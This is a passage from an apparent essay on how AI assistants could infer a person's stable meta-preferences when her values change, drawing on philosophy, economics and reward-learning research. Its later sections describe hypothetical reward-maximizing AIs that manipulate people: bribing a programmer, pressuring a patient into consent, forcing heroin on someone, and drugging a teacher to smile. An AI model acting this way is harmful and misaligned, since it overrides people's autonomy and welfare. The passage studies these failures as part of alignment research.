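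Pettigrew's first objection is that a constant value is often hard to find. If Aneri joins the police and comes to value conformity more, nothing as specific as the pleasure of eating seems to stay the same. The most natural candidate is that she always values getting what she endorses at the time. This isn't completely empty, since we can score each moment of her life by how far it gives her what she then endorses and add up the scores, but the result is real-time reward again.

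Pettigrew's second objection is that this constant value leads to the wrong advice. With the earlier numbers, and leaving aside the time it takes Aneri to change, the moment-by-moment score is 8 for the police and 7 for conservation, so she has to join the police. Her present values, by which police work is worth only 4, don't count, and wouldn't even if she found police work repugnant. He asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to change one's values completely whenever the new ones were easier to satisfy.

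Pettigrew's other example is Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing it, she will care a great deal about having finished a book and very little about the work itself. Once she has finished, she will no longer care. Suppose the book takes 100 weeks, an ordinary week is worth 1 to her, and a week spent on an unfinished book is worth 0. Writing then lowers her total by 100 points, and the finished book adds nothing, because by the time it exists she doesn't value it. By the moment-by-moment score, she should not write. But he thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to spend those weeks working toward the thing she values most.

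In a footnote, Pettigrew considers letting the self at each moment score the whole of Chinara's life instead of only that moment. The selves who are writing the book could then give the finished book its full value, and she might be right to start writing it. Pettigrew does not object to this version, because it amounts to an unweighted average of what all her selves want, which is a special case of his own theory. The constant element is then a rule for combining Chinara's values, which she may or may not accept.

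Pettigrew accepts that this further question would be confused if utilities were only a way of representing preferences. Chinara's present preferences might then already include how much she wants to defer to her other selves, and her utility function would record the result. But he is a realist about utilities. He thinks people have "local" values that really change, and that how these should affect the "global" values they use to make decisions is a substantive question. In the game with φ, v_t plays the local role and φ the global one. Someone who treats φ as only a representation can always have one, but then needs another argument for why an assistant should promote it.

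### Why a ranking of lives can still be a real preference

Even a ranking that Alice sincerely reports might not be a preference in the ordinary sense, because people may be unable to prefer one combination of life and values to another. Greaves and Lederman (2016) defend the view that people can have such preferences in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*.

They imagine two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena's extended preferences also cover the comparison between being herself, with her own tastes, eating meat, and being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. It is hard to say what she would be preferring. She can't be preferring a world in which she is identical to Laurence, because no such world is possible. Another proposal is that she only believes that one of them would be better off. But a belief about welfare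 isn't a preference, so it can't be used to explain welfare in terms of preferences.

Greaves and Lederman draw their answer from a familiar puzzle about belief. The philosopher John Perry was in a supermarket and knew that somebody was spilling sugar. He straightened the sack in his cart only when he realized that he was the one spilling it. He had learned which person in the world he was, not a new fact about the sugar. Philosophers represent such beliefs with centered worlds, which are pairs (w, i) of a possible world w and a person i in it. Preferences can rank these pairs too. Makena can rank (a world where Makena eats meat, Makena) above (a world where Laurence eats fish, Laurence), and both worlds are possible.

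She can prefer one of these pairs to another even though she can never choose between them, just as someone who is ill can prefer to be well even if there is no cure. On this account, ordinary preferences are a special case of extended preferences in which the person at the center stays the same, so extended preferences are no more mysterious than a preference for meat over fish.

Alice's φ requires a less demanding comparison than Makena's, since Alice only has to consider lives that she herself might lead. Greaves and Lederman suggest that we could treat each stage of a person's life in which her preferences are constant as a separate center. Alice can then rank being herself in 20 years with one set of values against being herself in 20 years with another. So it is coherent to say that she has a φ.

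However, they defend a ranking that Alice has now, which doesn't make φ constant. Whether she will still have that ranking later is a separate question about how stable meta-preferences are. For simplicity, they assume that each person has the same preferences in every world they consider. They say they do this to avoid the problem of fundamental changes of preference within a life, which they don't think anyone has solved. They also reject Harsanyi's claim that everyone has the same extended preferences, for the reason Broome gave.

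A person's real preference about a life need not be a good measure of how well that life goes. Greaves and Lederman describe Olga, an academic who cares about understanding, and Neil, a banker who cares about high earnings. Olga thinks so little of Neil's values that she might prefer them to be frustrated if she had them. She would then prefer an academic career with Neil's values to a banker's career with Neil's values. This is a genuine extended preference, but it conflicts with what someone with Neil's values would consider good for them. Similarly, Alice's φ at 30 might favor histories in which she is frustrated at 50.

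One could try to prevent this by idealizing the preferences, assuming that fully informed and rational people never rank a worse life above a better one. If such people can still disagree, a single dissenter is enough to make two lives incomparable, and Greaves and Lederman expect this to leave almost no comparisons between different people. If they can't disagree, then whether Olga counts as fully rational depends partly on whether she agrees with Neil's idealized preferences, which in turn depend on hers. Greaves and Lederman compare this to defining 1 + 1 = 2 as true if a rational agent believes it, when being rational partly means believing mathematical truths.

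They conclude that extended preferences make sense but are not a promising basis for comparing people's welfare. A defender of φ doesn't need such comparisons, because φ only has to belong to Alice. But the defender therefore can't assume that the history φ ranks highest is the one in which Alice's life goes best for her at every stage.

### Tests for a faithful φ

Four restrictions would keep φ from being a mere record of what someone did:

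- Whoever proposes φ states it before seeing the behavior that it is supposed to explain.
- φ has few adjustable quantities.
- The person recognizes φ as her own view, both before and after her values change.
- φ correctly predicts her choices in situations unlike those used to fit it.

Having few adjustable quantities isn't enough by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any full account of someone's goals and how she pursues them must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior. But a program that reproduces her behavior needs only a few extra lines to define R_π, the reward for doing whatever she does, so this empty account is always among the simplest.

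Recognition isn't conclusive either, since people can misremember what they used to want or agree with a description because it flatters them. It still matters because some preferences never appear in choices, as Greaves and Lederman's example of the ill person shows. Asking people both before and after the change also makes it less likely that φ reflects only the later self's view of the earlier one.

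Acquiring a taste for music can pass all four tests. Suppose φ gives musical enjoyment the same importance throughout a woman's life, and listening builds the skill that makes music easier to enjoy. The main other adjustable quantity is how fast her skill grows. If φ is right, she should listen less after losing some of her hearing, and as a beginner she should welcome a chance to become a better listener. The second prediction also tests for Broome's mistake. If she would turn down lessons even if they were free and took none of her time, then her skill is only a cause of her taste, and a formula that rises with skill misrepresents what she wants. If she would gladly take them, she also has a preference about her skill. She could recognize φ both before and after she acquires the taste, saying as a beginner that she would like to get more out of music and later that she now does.

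Religious conversion is much less likely to pass this test. A woman might be a committed atheist at 30 and join a strict religious community at 40. At 30, she thinks a life of prayer would be wasted even if she came to love it, and at 50 she thinks the same of the secular life she left, however happy she was. Unlike the beginner, who welcomes the lessons that will change her, she would have refused a painless course at 30 that would reliably make her a believer, and at 50 she would refuse one that would reliably undo her faith.

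Consider a woman who is an atheist at 30 and belongs to a religious community at 50. A defender of the model might say that the fixed parameter φ is her desire for a meaningful life, and she would probably agree at both ages that she wanted one. But this φ would have fitted just as well if she had remained an atheist, joined a different religion or left the community after a year, so it doesn't predict which of these she would do. A more specific desire, such as to live by the truth about God, does better for some converts. It predicts that they would leave if they stopped believing, and it treats their conversion as a change of belief. But it can't explain a woman who rejects the religious life at 30 whether or not its doctrines are true, and embraces it at 50 for the kind of life it is.

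For a woman who converts from a secular to a religious life at 40, a parameter φ that ranks secular lives above religious ones describes her preferences accurately at 30 but not at 50. The reverse ranking is accurate only after she converts. A φ that ranks highest the history in which she is secular until 40 and religious afterwards would fit everything she did, but she would have rejected it at 30, and nobody would have had a reason to propose it before she converted.

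## Whether behavior can reveal the parameter

Even if Alice has a faithful φ, the assistant has to infer it from her behavior, and she always acts on the values she has at the time.

### When choices carry no information about φ

In the extreme case, v_t alone determines how Alice acts:

π(h | s, v, φ) = π(h | s, v).

To make the task as easy as possible, let the assistant see her values as well as her actions. Its record D then contains every state, every v_t and every action. Given φ and the assistant's own actions, the probability of this record is

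P(D | φ) = P(s_0, v_0) Π_t π(h_t | s_t, v_t) P(s_{t+1}, v_{t+1} | s_t, v_t, h_t, a_t).

The right-hand side does not contain φ, so the record is equally probable under every φ. If we call this probability L, Bayes' rule gives

P(φ | D) = L P(φ) / Σ_φ′ L P(φ′) = P(φ).

The assistant's beliefs about φ don't change, whether it watches her for a week or 50 years. If it can't see her values, it has to sum the expression over every value trajectory she might have had, but φ doesn't appear in that sum either.

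An assistant can still learn a lot about everything other than φ. Carroll and colleagues outline a method that groups people who are in the same cognitive state, runs a reward-learning technique on each group, and uses many recorded histories to estimate how people move between states. With enough data, an assistant could know how Bob scores conspiracy content under each set of values and how likely a video is to convert him, but its belief about his φ would still equal its prior.

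A designer could get around this by assuming a link between φ and the values people start with. Suppose 80% of people whose φ protects their health start out valuing health, compared with 40% of people whose φ defers to their current wishes. Seeing that Alice values health then raises the probability that her φ is protective from 50% to 67%. But the designer can't estimate the 80% and the 40% from other people's everyday choices, because those choices carry no information about φ either.

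The assistant therefore needs to observe choices that φ affects. The obvious candidates are choices about Alice's own future values or options, such as her request to be refused unhealthy food. But she also makes these choices with the values she has at the time, which may be enough to explain them. If she cares about her health today, she may want to prevent next month's burger for that reason alone, even if she has no view about how her values should develop.

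Suppose the assistant considers three explanations of how Alice decides whether to ask for such refusals, with these probabilities that she will ask:

| What guides her choice | While worried about her health | While craving a burger |
|---|---|---|
| A φ that protects her health | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A φ that defers to current wishes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Her present values alone | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If the three explanations start out equally likely, then after Alice makes a request while worried, the protective φ and present values alone each have a probability of 46%. Later, while she craves a burger, the assistant asks whether she wants to renew the request. If she does, the protective φ rises to 77%. If she declines, it falls to 36%, and present values alone rises to 55%. A commitment choice is most informative when it goes against what she wants at the time. Alice's two requests in Carroll and colleagues'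 story both matched what she wanted at the time, so we would expect the same requests even if no φ guided her.

### Preferences and mistakes

More observation can't replace the assumptions behind that table. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. They suppose that an observer already knows her policy π for every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behavior if

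p(R) = π.

Every reward function R has a compatible planner p, since a planner could produce the policy π whatever reward function it received. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

We might hope to rule out strange pairs by preferring simple explanations. But every sensible pair has a twin that is about as simple. Define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

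so the pair (−p, −R) fits the same behavior. If one account is that Alice wants to be healthy and usually acts sensibly, the other is that she wants to be ill and reliably fails. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the description.

Simplicity also favors the empty account described earlier, in which Alice is rewarded for doing whatever she does. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence their bids for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that such details make any sensible pair much more complex than the empty account.

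Some ambiguities about rewards, like the scale of a single reward function, are harmless. Watching a perfectly rational person in many different environments can settle much of the rest, but more environments may not help if the person is irrational. An AI that knows nothing about the true reward also has no safe policy, because any policy will fall short under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

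People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, called normative assumptions. We assume, for example, that a beginner who loses at chess was trying to win.

A shared assumption of this kind is harder to find for φ. Alice's order for fast food was a mistake if φ protects her health, but if φ defers to her current wishes, the mistake was her attempt to bind herself. The planner has to specify which was the mistake, and people disagree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. A designer could assume that requests made calmly and repeated over months reveal φ better than requests made while hungry. That assumption is plausible, but it already partly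 decides whether Alice's calm requests or her hungry ones have authority.

### Bob and Diana

An assistant that knew every reward function and every transition could still not know what it should do. Carroll and colleagues argue this with their example of an AI personal trainer, which uses the same numbers as Bob's example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. The trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be tired and won't want it to.

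Tired Diana corresponds to Bob with his natural values, and energized Diana to Bob as a conspiracy theorist. Many people would favor the preferences of energized Diana and of Bob with his natural values, but a rule that looks only at the scores and transitions can't favor both. Optimizing initial reward means leaving both of them alone, while optimizing final reward means nudging Diana and converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has one correct answer, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it. They don't insist on the intuition about Diana, since she might reasonably want the trainer to leave her in peace.

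One reply is that if Diana's case really differs from Bob's, some fact makes it different, and the model should include that fact. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result partly relies on an incomplete description, but answer that it will be very hard in practice to include everything that matters and to get people to express it as rewards. They think a reward-learning method could easily produce the same numbers for both cases, especially if nothing makes scores comparable between a person's different selves.

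The reply works better for φ than for the objectives Carroll and colleagues compare, because φ can take into account how a change came about. Suppose Diana signed up for the trainer before it had ever nudged her, while Bob asked for conspiracy content only after the AI had shown him some. Once the history includes these facts, the two cases are no longer identical, and the nudge can be acceptable and the video unacceptable under the same φ. If a short list of such facts covers most cases, a designer could include them all. Carroll and colleagues doubt this for open-ended systems such as social media feeds, which may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once.

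An assistant that has seen Diana sign up still has to learn whether her φ gives weight to prior consent, because including a fact doesn't show how much it matters. To find out, the assistant would have to see her accept some changes in herself and refuse others, with and without prior consent.

### One record, two explanations

Economists face an easier version of the problem when they ask whether someone's tastes have changed at all. Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, give an example in which spending can't answer this. A person divides her wealth between three periods. At first her utility function is

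U₁ = c₁^α₁ c₂^α₂ c₃^α₃,

where c_t is what she consumes in period t and the exponents add up to 1. In the second period her tastes change, and she divides what is left according to

U₂ = c₂^β₂ c₃^β₃, with β₂ + β₃ = 1.

Exponents of this kind give the share of her money that she spends in each period. Suppose the α's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, β₂ is 2/3, and she has $100. She spends $40 in the first period and plans to spend $30 in each of the others. Then her tastes change, and she spends $40 in the second period and $20 in the third. But someone whose tastes never changed, with the fixed utility function c₁^0.4 c₂^0.4 c₃^0.2, would also spend $40, $40 and $20. The two people would spend the same way at any prices and any level of wealth.

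We could tell them apart if we knew her original plan, because only the person whose tastes change would plan to spend $30 in the second period. Many experiments therefore ask people to choose in advance and later let them revise their choice. In a well-known study by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they unexpectedly got to choose again.

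This looks like a change of preference, but Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that it need not be. Suppose that 80% of the time someone will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 point, and 20% of the time she will feel too full and prefer the healthy one by 5. She doesn't yet know which it will be. Choosing the healthy snack in advance is better on average by

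0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.

She therefore chooses the healthy snack and changes her mind 80% of the time, though she has always evaluated each circumstance the same way.

In the simplest setting, where options lie along a line and preferences have a single peak, the data rule out such an explanation only if she prefers one option to another in advance and always has the opposite preference later. Such reversals are rare. Strack and Taubinsky conclude in the version published in 2026 that experiments with revised choices need stronger assumptions than researchers may have realized.

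Prices can help. Suppose each point in the snack example is worth a dollar, and money matters equally to her whether she is hungry or full. She should then pay up to 20 cents in advance to get the healthy snack. If she would pay $3, new information about her appetite can't explain the difference, provided she predicts her appetite correctly. But even measuring the difference precisely doesn't establish whether φ matches her preferences when she offers the $3 or when she later wants the other snack.

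### Choosing among menus

Another source of evidence is how people choose the options they will have later. Economists call a set of such options a menu. In 1979 David Kreps proposed that someone unsure of her future tastes might prefer a larger menu because it keeps her options open. We can write the value of a menu A as

V(A) = Σ_i p_i max_{x in A} u_i(x),

where p_i is the probability that she will have tastes i, and u_i is how she would then score each option.

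In 2001 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended this approach to menus of lotteries. They showed that, under suitable conditions, Alice's ranking of menus determines which future tastes she considers possible, but not how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she gives even odds to wanting a salad and wanting a burger, and the dish she wants will be worth 1 to her. Now suppose she expects to want the burger only 20% of the time, but that it will then be worth 4. The second description multiplies the value of every menu by 1.6, so the ranking is the same. So we can't tell from her choices among menus whether she expects a craving to be likely or intense. This is a serious gap for an assistant deciding how much weight to give each future self, and it is the same problem of scale that arose for Bob.

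Other work closes part of this gap with further assumptions or richer data. *On the identification of changing tastes* (Mihm and Ozbek, 2019) identifies how someone expects her preferences to change, using the idea that people's rankings often stay monotone while their tastes change. In *Randomly Evolving Tastes and Delayed Commitment*, behavior uniquely identifies the random process by which a person thinks her tastes will evolve. Both results are about her beliefs about how v will change, whereas φ represents her ranking of the ways it might change. Someone who expects to like fish more next year may want a menu with fish on it without caring whether her taste changes.

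In Kreps's model a larger menu is never worse, so it can't explain why Alice would want fewer options. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) develops a model that can. Suppose she prefers a menu with only a salad to one with a salad and a burger, and is indifferent between the menu with both and one with only a burger. She must expect to choose the burger when both are available, since adding a salad to the burger-only menu doesn't improve it for her. Her choices between menus at one moment thus reveal how she expects to behave later.

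Gul and Pesendorfer then give two explanations of the same behavior. Their example is a consumer who puts her money into an asset she can't sell early, but here it is in terms of Alice's meals:

| Explanation | Earlier ranking, best first | Later ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes change | Salad, whether or not there is a burger on the menu; then burger | Burger; then salad, whether or not there is a burger on the menu |
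| One constant ranking | Salad with no burger on the menu; burger; salad with a burger on the menu | The same |

Under the constant ranking, a burger on the menu is a temptation so strong that resisting it would be worse than giving in. Both explanations predict that Alice will remove the burger in advance if she can and eat it if she can't. But removing it helps her at both times if the ranking is constant, whereas it helps the earlier Alice at the expense of the later one if her tastes change.

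This constant ranking could be part of φ, so a φ can describe Alice's commitment. But her behavior doesn't favor this explanation over changing tastes. Gul and Pesendorfer also prove that a model of temptation can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits the standard model of changing tastes. They prefer the constant ranking because it makes welfare easier to judge, but that practical advantage isn't evidence about what Alice wants.

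### Paying to have fewer options

Temptation doesn't have to be irresistible. In an earlier model, from 2001, Gul and Pesendorfer let a person resist it at a cost. Write u(x) for how good an option is when there is no temptation and w(x) for how tempting it is. The value of a menu is then

V(A) = max_{x in A} [u(x) + w(x)] − max_{y in A} w(y).

Let the salad have u = 5 and w = 0, and the burger u = 2 and w = 2. Alone, the salad is worth 5 and the burger 2. With both on the menu, Alice picks the salad, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2, but having to resist the burger lowers the menu's value by 2, to 3. She would therefore pay to remove the burger, even though she doesn't expect to choose it.

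Her ranking of the menus has another possible explanation. If she felt no strain but expected to give in two-thirds of the time, the larger menu would also be worth (1/3) × 5 + (2/3) × 2 = 3. To separate the two explanations, we need to know what she expects to do and what she does when both options are available.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed an experiment to measure all of this. She recruited 120 participants at New York University for a tedious task. They watched a four-digit number that changed every second and earned $2 each time they correctly entered the latest number at one of five random prompts. The temptation was to read another participant's account of an incredible or strange event in their life. Anyone who read it lost the pay for one prompt.

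Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and the freedom to decide during the task. Half the time, Toussaert gave them the freedom to decide regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, a lottery favored the menus they had ranked higher. This let her observe people facing a temptation they had wanted to avoid.

Of the 120 participants, 43 (36%) put no access first, the freedom to decide second and certain access last, as someone who finds self-control effortful would. Only one of these 43 predicted that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Of the 27 who had to decide for themselves, one read it. Another 41 participants preferred flexibility, putting the freedom to decide first. Only 2.5% gave the ranking of someone who expects to give in to temptation.

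This supports using commitment choices as evidence, since they revealed something that ordinary choices would have hidden. Eight participants who were indifferent between having no access to the story and being free to decide also had to decide for themselves, and one of them read it. An observer who saw only who read the story would have had trouble telling people who were resisting a temptation from people who didn't feel one.

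One reason for caution is that the share with the self-control ranking fell to 23% when Toussaert asked participants to spend money or extra time to get their preferred menu. The original 43 would pay the equivalent of only 14 cents on average to remove the choice. She also notes that in an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 59% of participants wanted to commit themselves when it was free, but almost none did when it cost 25 cents.

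Because reading the story had a cost, a wish to block it might also reflect concern about money or about concentrating on the task. Toussaert found that willingness to pay rose with interest in the story and not with the perceived chance of reading it, which favors temptation as the explanation. Participants who had to decide for themselves were also 32% to 52% less likely to answer every prompt correctly. We would expect this if resisting took effort, but the difference was only marginally significant once she controlled for their rankings, and the sample was small.

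The experiment took place within two hours, so it can't show whether anyone's ranking would have lasted. It measured whether people wanted to avoid a temptation, which is only a small part of a ranking of value trajectories.

People who commit themselves may not be the ones who most need to. Toussaert cites field studies in which people who committed to their food choices had previously been less likely to switch to unhealthy food, and people who committed to going to the gym were more likely to go regularly already. An assistant therefore shouldn't infer much when someone doesn't ask for help. Alice may have a φ that protects her health and still not ask, because she doesn't foresee her cravings.

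A better test of φ would change someone's values while keeping her options the same. We could offer Alice a free treatment that removes her craving for burgers, at a time when she can't get one. If she wants the treatment even while the craving is strong, she has a preference about the craving itself. But she might only want relief from discomfort, so we should also offer a treatment that removes the discomfort and leaves her taste for burgers intact.

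### Finding out what one likes

A person's behavior can change because she has learned something about a preference that stayed the same. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that assists such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options, or arms, whose average rewards she doesn't know. In the assisted version, the average rewards stay fixed, and the person suggests an arm to the robot, which pulls that arm or another one. She then sees the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

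If the person already knows what she likes and suggests the best arm most often, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most and make only a finite number of mistakes on average. If she is still learning, the same robot can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose a new dish is better on average but disappoints Alice the first time. She goes back to her usual order, the robot keeps serving what she orders most, and neither tries the new dish again. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that a robot can avoid it by trying every arm again at longer and longer intervals, provided the person most often suggests whichever arm has done best so far.

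They also simulated people who used five learning strategies on four arms over 50 rounds. One strategy mostly picks the arm with the best record and sometimes picks at random. A robot with a correct model of this learner raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by 3.95. After five choices, a robot that made this assumption had a worse estimate than its prior for three of the five strategies.

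The best learners were not always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an arm that just gave a reward and switch after one that didn't. Someone who follows it without help keeps making mistakes forever. But the robot can infer the last reward from each suggestion, so with the right robot the pair can do as well as the best possible learner. Similarly, an assistant can probably learn more about φ from someone whose commitments follow a clear pattern than from someone who is better at managing her own cravings.

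Someone who discovers that she likes tea and someone who acquires a taste for it may both start to ask for tea after a few cups, but Chan and colleagues' model is right only for the first. The difference matters because a robot that assumes people are discovering what they already like has a reason to make them try things. In one variant of the game, the trained robot began by pulling all the arms so that the person could find out what they were like. An assistant that treated Bob this way would show him conspiracy videos to help him explore, and when he then asked for more, it would conclude that he had always liked them.

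An accurate forecast can help distinguish a lack of information from an objection to changing. Someone who only lacks information about a dish should welcome it once she believes she will enjoy it. If Bob believes he would love the videos after watching a few and still refuses, ignorance doesn't explain his refusal. He objects to becoming someone who would love them, but the assistant can only learn this by asking him.

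### Asking the person

The game assumes that Alice knows φ from the start, so asking her seems easier than inferring φ from her meals. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* objects that assistance games give an AI no principled reason to trust what people say over what they do, or the reverse. Someone may sincerely say that she wants to stop procrastinating, yet keep doing it. If the AI assumes that she knows her true reward and that she acts on it, it could treat either her words or her behavior as the error.

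The post proposes that in such cases the AI start with the preferences a person's behavior reveals and correct them for biases. Something counts as a bias only if the person would regard it as one at some level. Higher-order preferences override lower ones. If she wants to procrastinate less but cares even more about keeping her imagination, the AI should help her procrastinate less only as far as her imagination doesn't suffer. This rule is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a fairly attractive one. It also rules out the twin on which Alice wants to be ill, as long as we believe her when she says she doesn't.

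But the same post assumes that people have only "noisy knowledge" of their meta-preferences, which conflicts with the assumption that Alice knows φ. This affects how much weight the assistant should give her answers. Suppose she identifies her own φ correctly 70% of the time, and the assistant starts at even odds. One answer in favor of a protective φ should raise its probability to 70%, but an assistant that assumes she knows φ would be close to certain. Three such answers should raise the probability to 93% if their errors are independent. If the same worried mood determined all three, it should stay at 70%.

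Alice's answers can also depend on how questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. An assistant can allow for a leading question if it knows how the question affects Alice's answers, as in the earlier example about fast food, but not if it misjudges the effect. If the question leads her to form a view where she had none, her answer doesn't reveal a φ that existed before the game.

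*Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests using data the AI could not have influenced, such as a person's behavior over the past year. The AI would then estimate which meta-preferences she would have endorsed during that year if someone had asked her. According to the post, the AI could still affect the result by choosing which questions to imagine.

It would be more practical to ask Alice about specific pairs of histories, with neutral wording, at times when her values differ. For example, the assistant could ask her after a checkup, and again when she is hungry, whether she would rather lose her concern for her health and be content or keep it and struggle. If her answers agree, the assistant has good evidence of a φ that guides her across those changes. If they vary with her appetite, asking more often will improve the assistant's estimate of v, but the assistant still won't know which answer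 to act on.

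## What an assistant does when it maximizes such a parameter

Suppose Alice's answers do agree, and the assistant becomes sure of her φ. Because φ never changes, the assistant could not steer its own beliefs toward a convenient answer. But it can still steer Alice's preferences, and some versions of φ reward it for doing so.

### Fixed rewards that pay for manipulation

An AI that adopts whichever goal its programmer names, "cake" or "death", has a reason to bribe him into naming the easier one. This looks like a faulty way of learning. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong points out that the same behavior also maximizes a single reward that never changes:

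R = I_cake R_cake + I_death R_death.

I_cake is 1 if the programmer says "cake" and 0 otherwise, and I_death works the same way for "death". Suppose the reward function R gives the AI 1 point for producing cake after he says "cake", and 10 for producing death after he says "death". If the AI is certain of R, it has nothing left to learn, so there is no learning process to rig. It will still bribe him to say "death" if the bribe reduces its reward by less than 9 points.

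Nobody would choose that reward on purpose, but Armstrong's next example sounds sensible. An operation would help a patient, and the AI may not operate without her consent:

R = I_consent R_operation + I_no consent R_no operation.

If the operation is worth 10 points with consent and leaving her alone is worth 4, the AI gains 6 points by getting her to agree. A good doctor would try to persuade her too. But the AI gets the same 6 points whether it explains the operation clearly, exaggerates the danger of going without it or wears her down. Armstrong sees no reason why people's real preferences couldn't take this form. He says the hard part is defining which ways of convincing someone are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent.

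His third example concerns heroin. If the AI asks someone whether she wants heroin before she has had any, she says no. If it forces heroin on her and then asks, she says yes. An AI that knows both facts can explain them with

R = I_asked R_no heroin + I_forced R_heroin,

where I_asked is 1 if the AI asks first and I_forced is 1 if it forces the drug on her before asking. This reward ranks whole histories, so φ could contain it. If the AI can score more by supplying an addict than by keeping heroin away from someone who doesn't want it, it will force the drug on her.

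The forum post *Heroin model* puts numbers on a similar case. The AI either forces heroin on a person or doesn't, and she then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The AI considers 25 possible rewards, one for each combination of an attitude she might have if forced and an attitude she might have if not. A strong preference counts for 2 points and a mild one for 1. At first the AI gives a probability of 45% to her strongly disliking heroin in both cases and 45% to her mildly disliking it in both. The expected score for forcing it on her is then at most

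0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15,

so the AI leaves her alone. Then it learns how people really behave. After a forced dose they desperately seek more, and otherwise they moderately avoid the drug. The AI assumes that people are rational, and only one of the 25 rewards fits such behavior in a rational person: she strongly likes heroin if the AI forces it on her and mildly dislikes it if not. Under this reward, forcing it scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 1, so the AI forces it.

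Knowing more about people has made this AI more dangerous. It updates correctly and treats her reward as a fact about the past that it can't influence, but it wrongly assumes that her craving after the injection shows how she ranks the injection. If it had instead assumed that heroin overwrites what she wants, the craving would not be evidence about φ.

A commenter on the post objects that the AI's choice is undefined. The person's behavior fits just as well with a reward that subtracts 1,000 points from any history with a forced injection, because she can't prevent the injection and would seek more heroin afterwards either way. Under that reward, forcing heroin on her scores −998, so what happens to her depends on the AI's prior. The commenter suggests comparing the two branches by looking at what she does to cause or prevent the injection. Locking her door against the AI, for example, would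 be evidence for the large penalty. But in the model she has no such opportunity, and an assistant that acts before Alice has a chance to refuse would have equally little evidence.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* comes closest to discussing the repair. In its example, the AI can begin by manipulating the person, such as by drugging her or feeding her propaganda. She then pursues one reward if it does this and another if it doesn't. A reward that depends only on the current state and actions can't represent this, so the post considers rewards that depend on complete histories. One fixed parameter can then cover both cases, and the AI is "technically immune to bias issues". But the post objects that this parameter is false, because the person knows what she wanted before the manipulation and not the combined ranking. It adds that the AI still chooses her reward in practice, because it manipulates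 her whenever it expects the resulting reward to be easier to maximize.

These objections are strongest against a φ that scores each branch by the values the person has in it. An alternative φ scores every branch by what she would have said at the start. Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual" method of this kind, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. It would protect her in the heroin example, since she would have said no.

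However, as Derek's case showed, a standard set at the start can still reward influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, which they admit is implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original values, but scores −5 by his new, anxious ones.

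### Shah's replies

Shah answered that his claim was only about rigging. He agreed that Armstrong's examples were problems, but saw them as problems with the reward. He saw no reason to expect a bad prior or update rule to cause harm through rigging rather than through any of the other ways maximizing a reward can go wrong.

In the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Shah describes what could go wrong if a designer solved an assistance game in which people are noisily rational, then used the resulting policy in the real world. The AI might give someone a little heroin to find out whether she likes it. When she asks for more, it concludes that she loves heroin and keeps her supplied. The AI is mistaken, but it never gives her heroin to produce convenient evidence. Armstrong replies that an AI would run this experiment only if it couldn't predict the result.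 If it could, it would skip the experiment and start supplying her.

The person ends up addicted either way, so the difference matters mainly to whoever has to fix the system, because a rigged learning process and a false assumption about people need different repairs.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, points out that in an assistance game the person is a player, and can try to tell the AI what would be good for her. Armstrong accepts that this makes the game slightly safer. The person can say "don't give me heroin", and once the AI has asked her, it can no longer reach the history in which it forced heroin on her before asking. But an AI that can predict all her behavior already knows when she would object, so hearing the objection doesn't change its estimate of φ. It would also notice that people can come to endorse things they would have wanted to avoid, and could exploit this in a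 way she hadn't thought to forbid.

Even a simple reward can have this effect. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI with a fixed reward for how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does can change that reward, so its learning isn't rigged, but it has a strong incentive to inject her with a drug that makes her smile. The commenter suggests that a safer design would represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. The game with φ already does this by recording v separately in the history, but it still needs a φ that restricts how the assistant may act on v.

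### Persuasion and force

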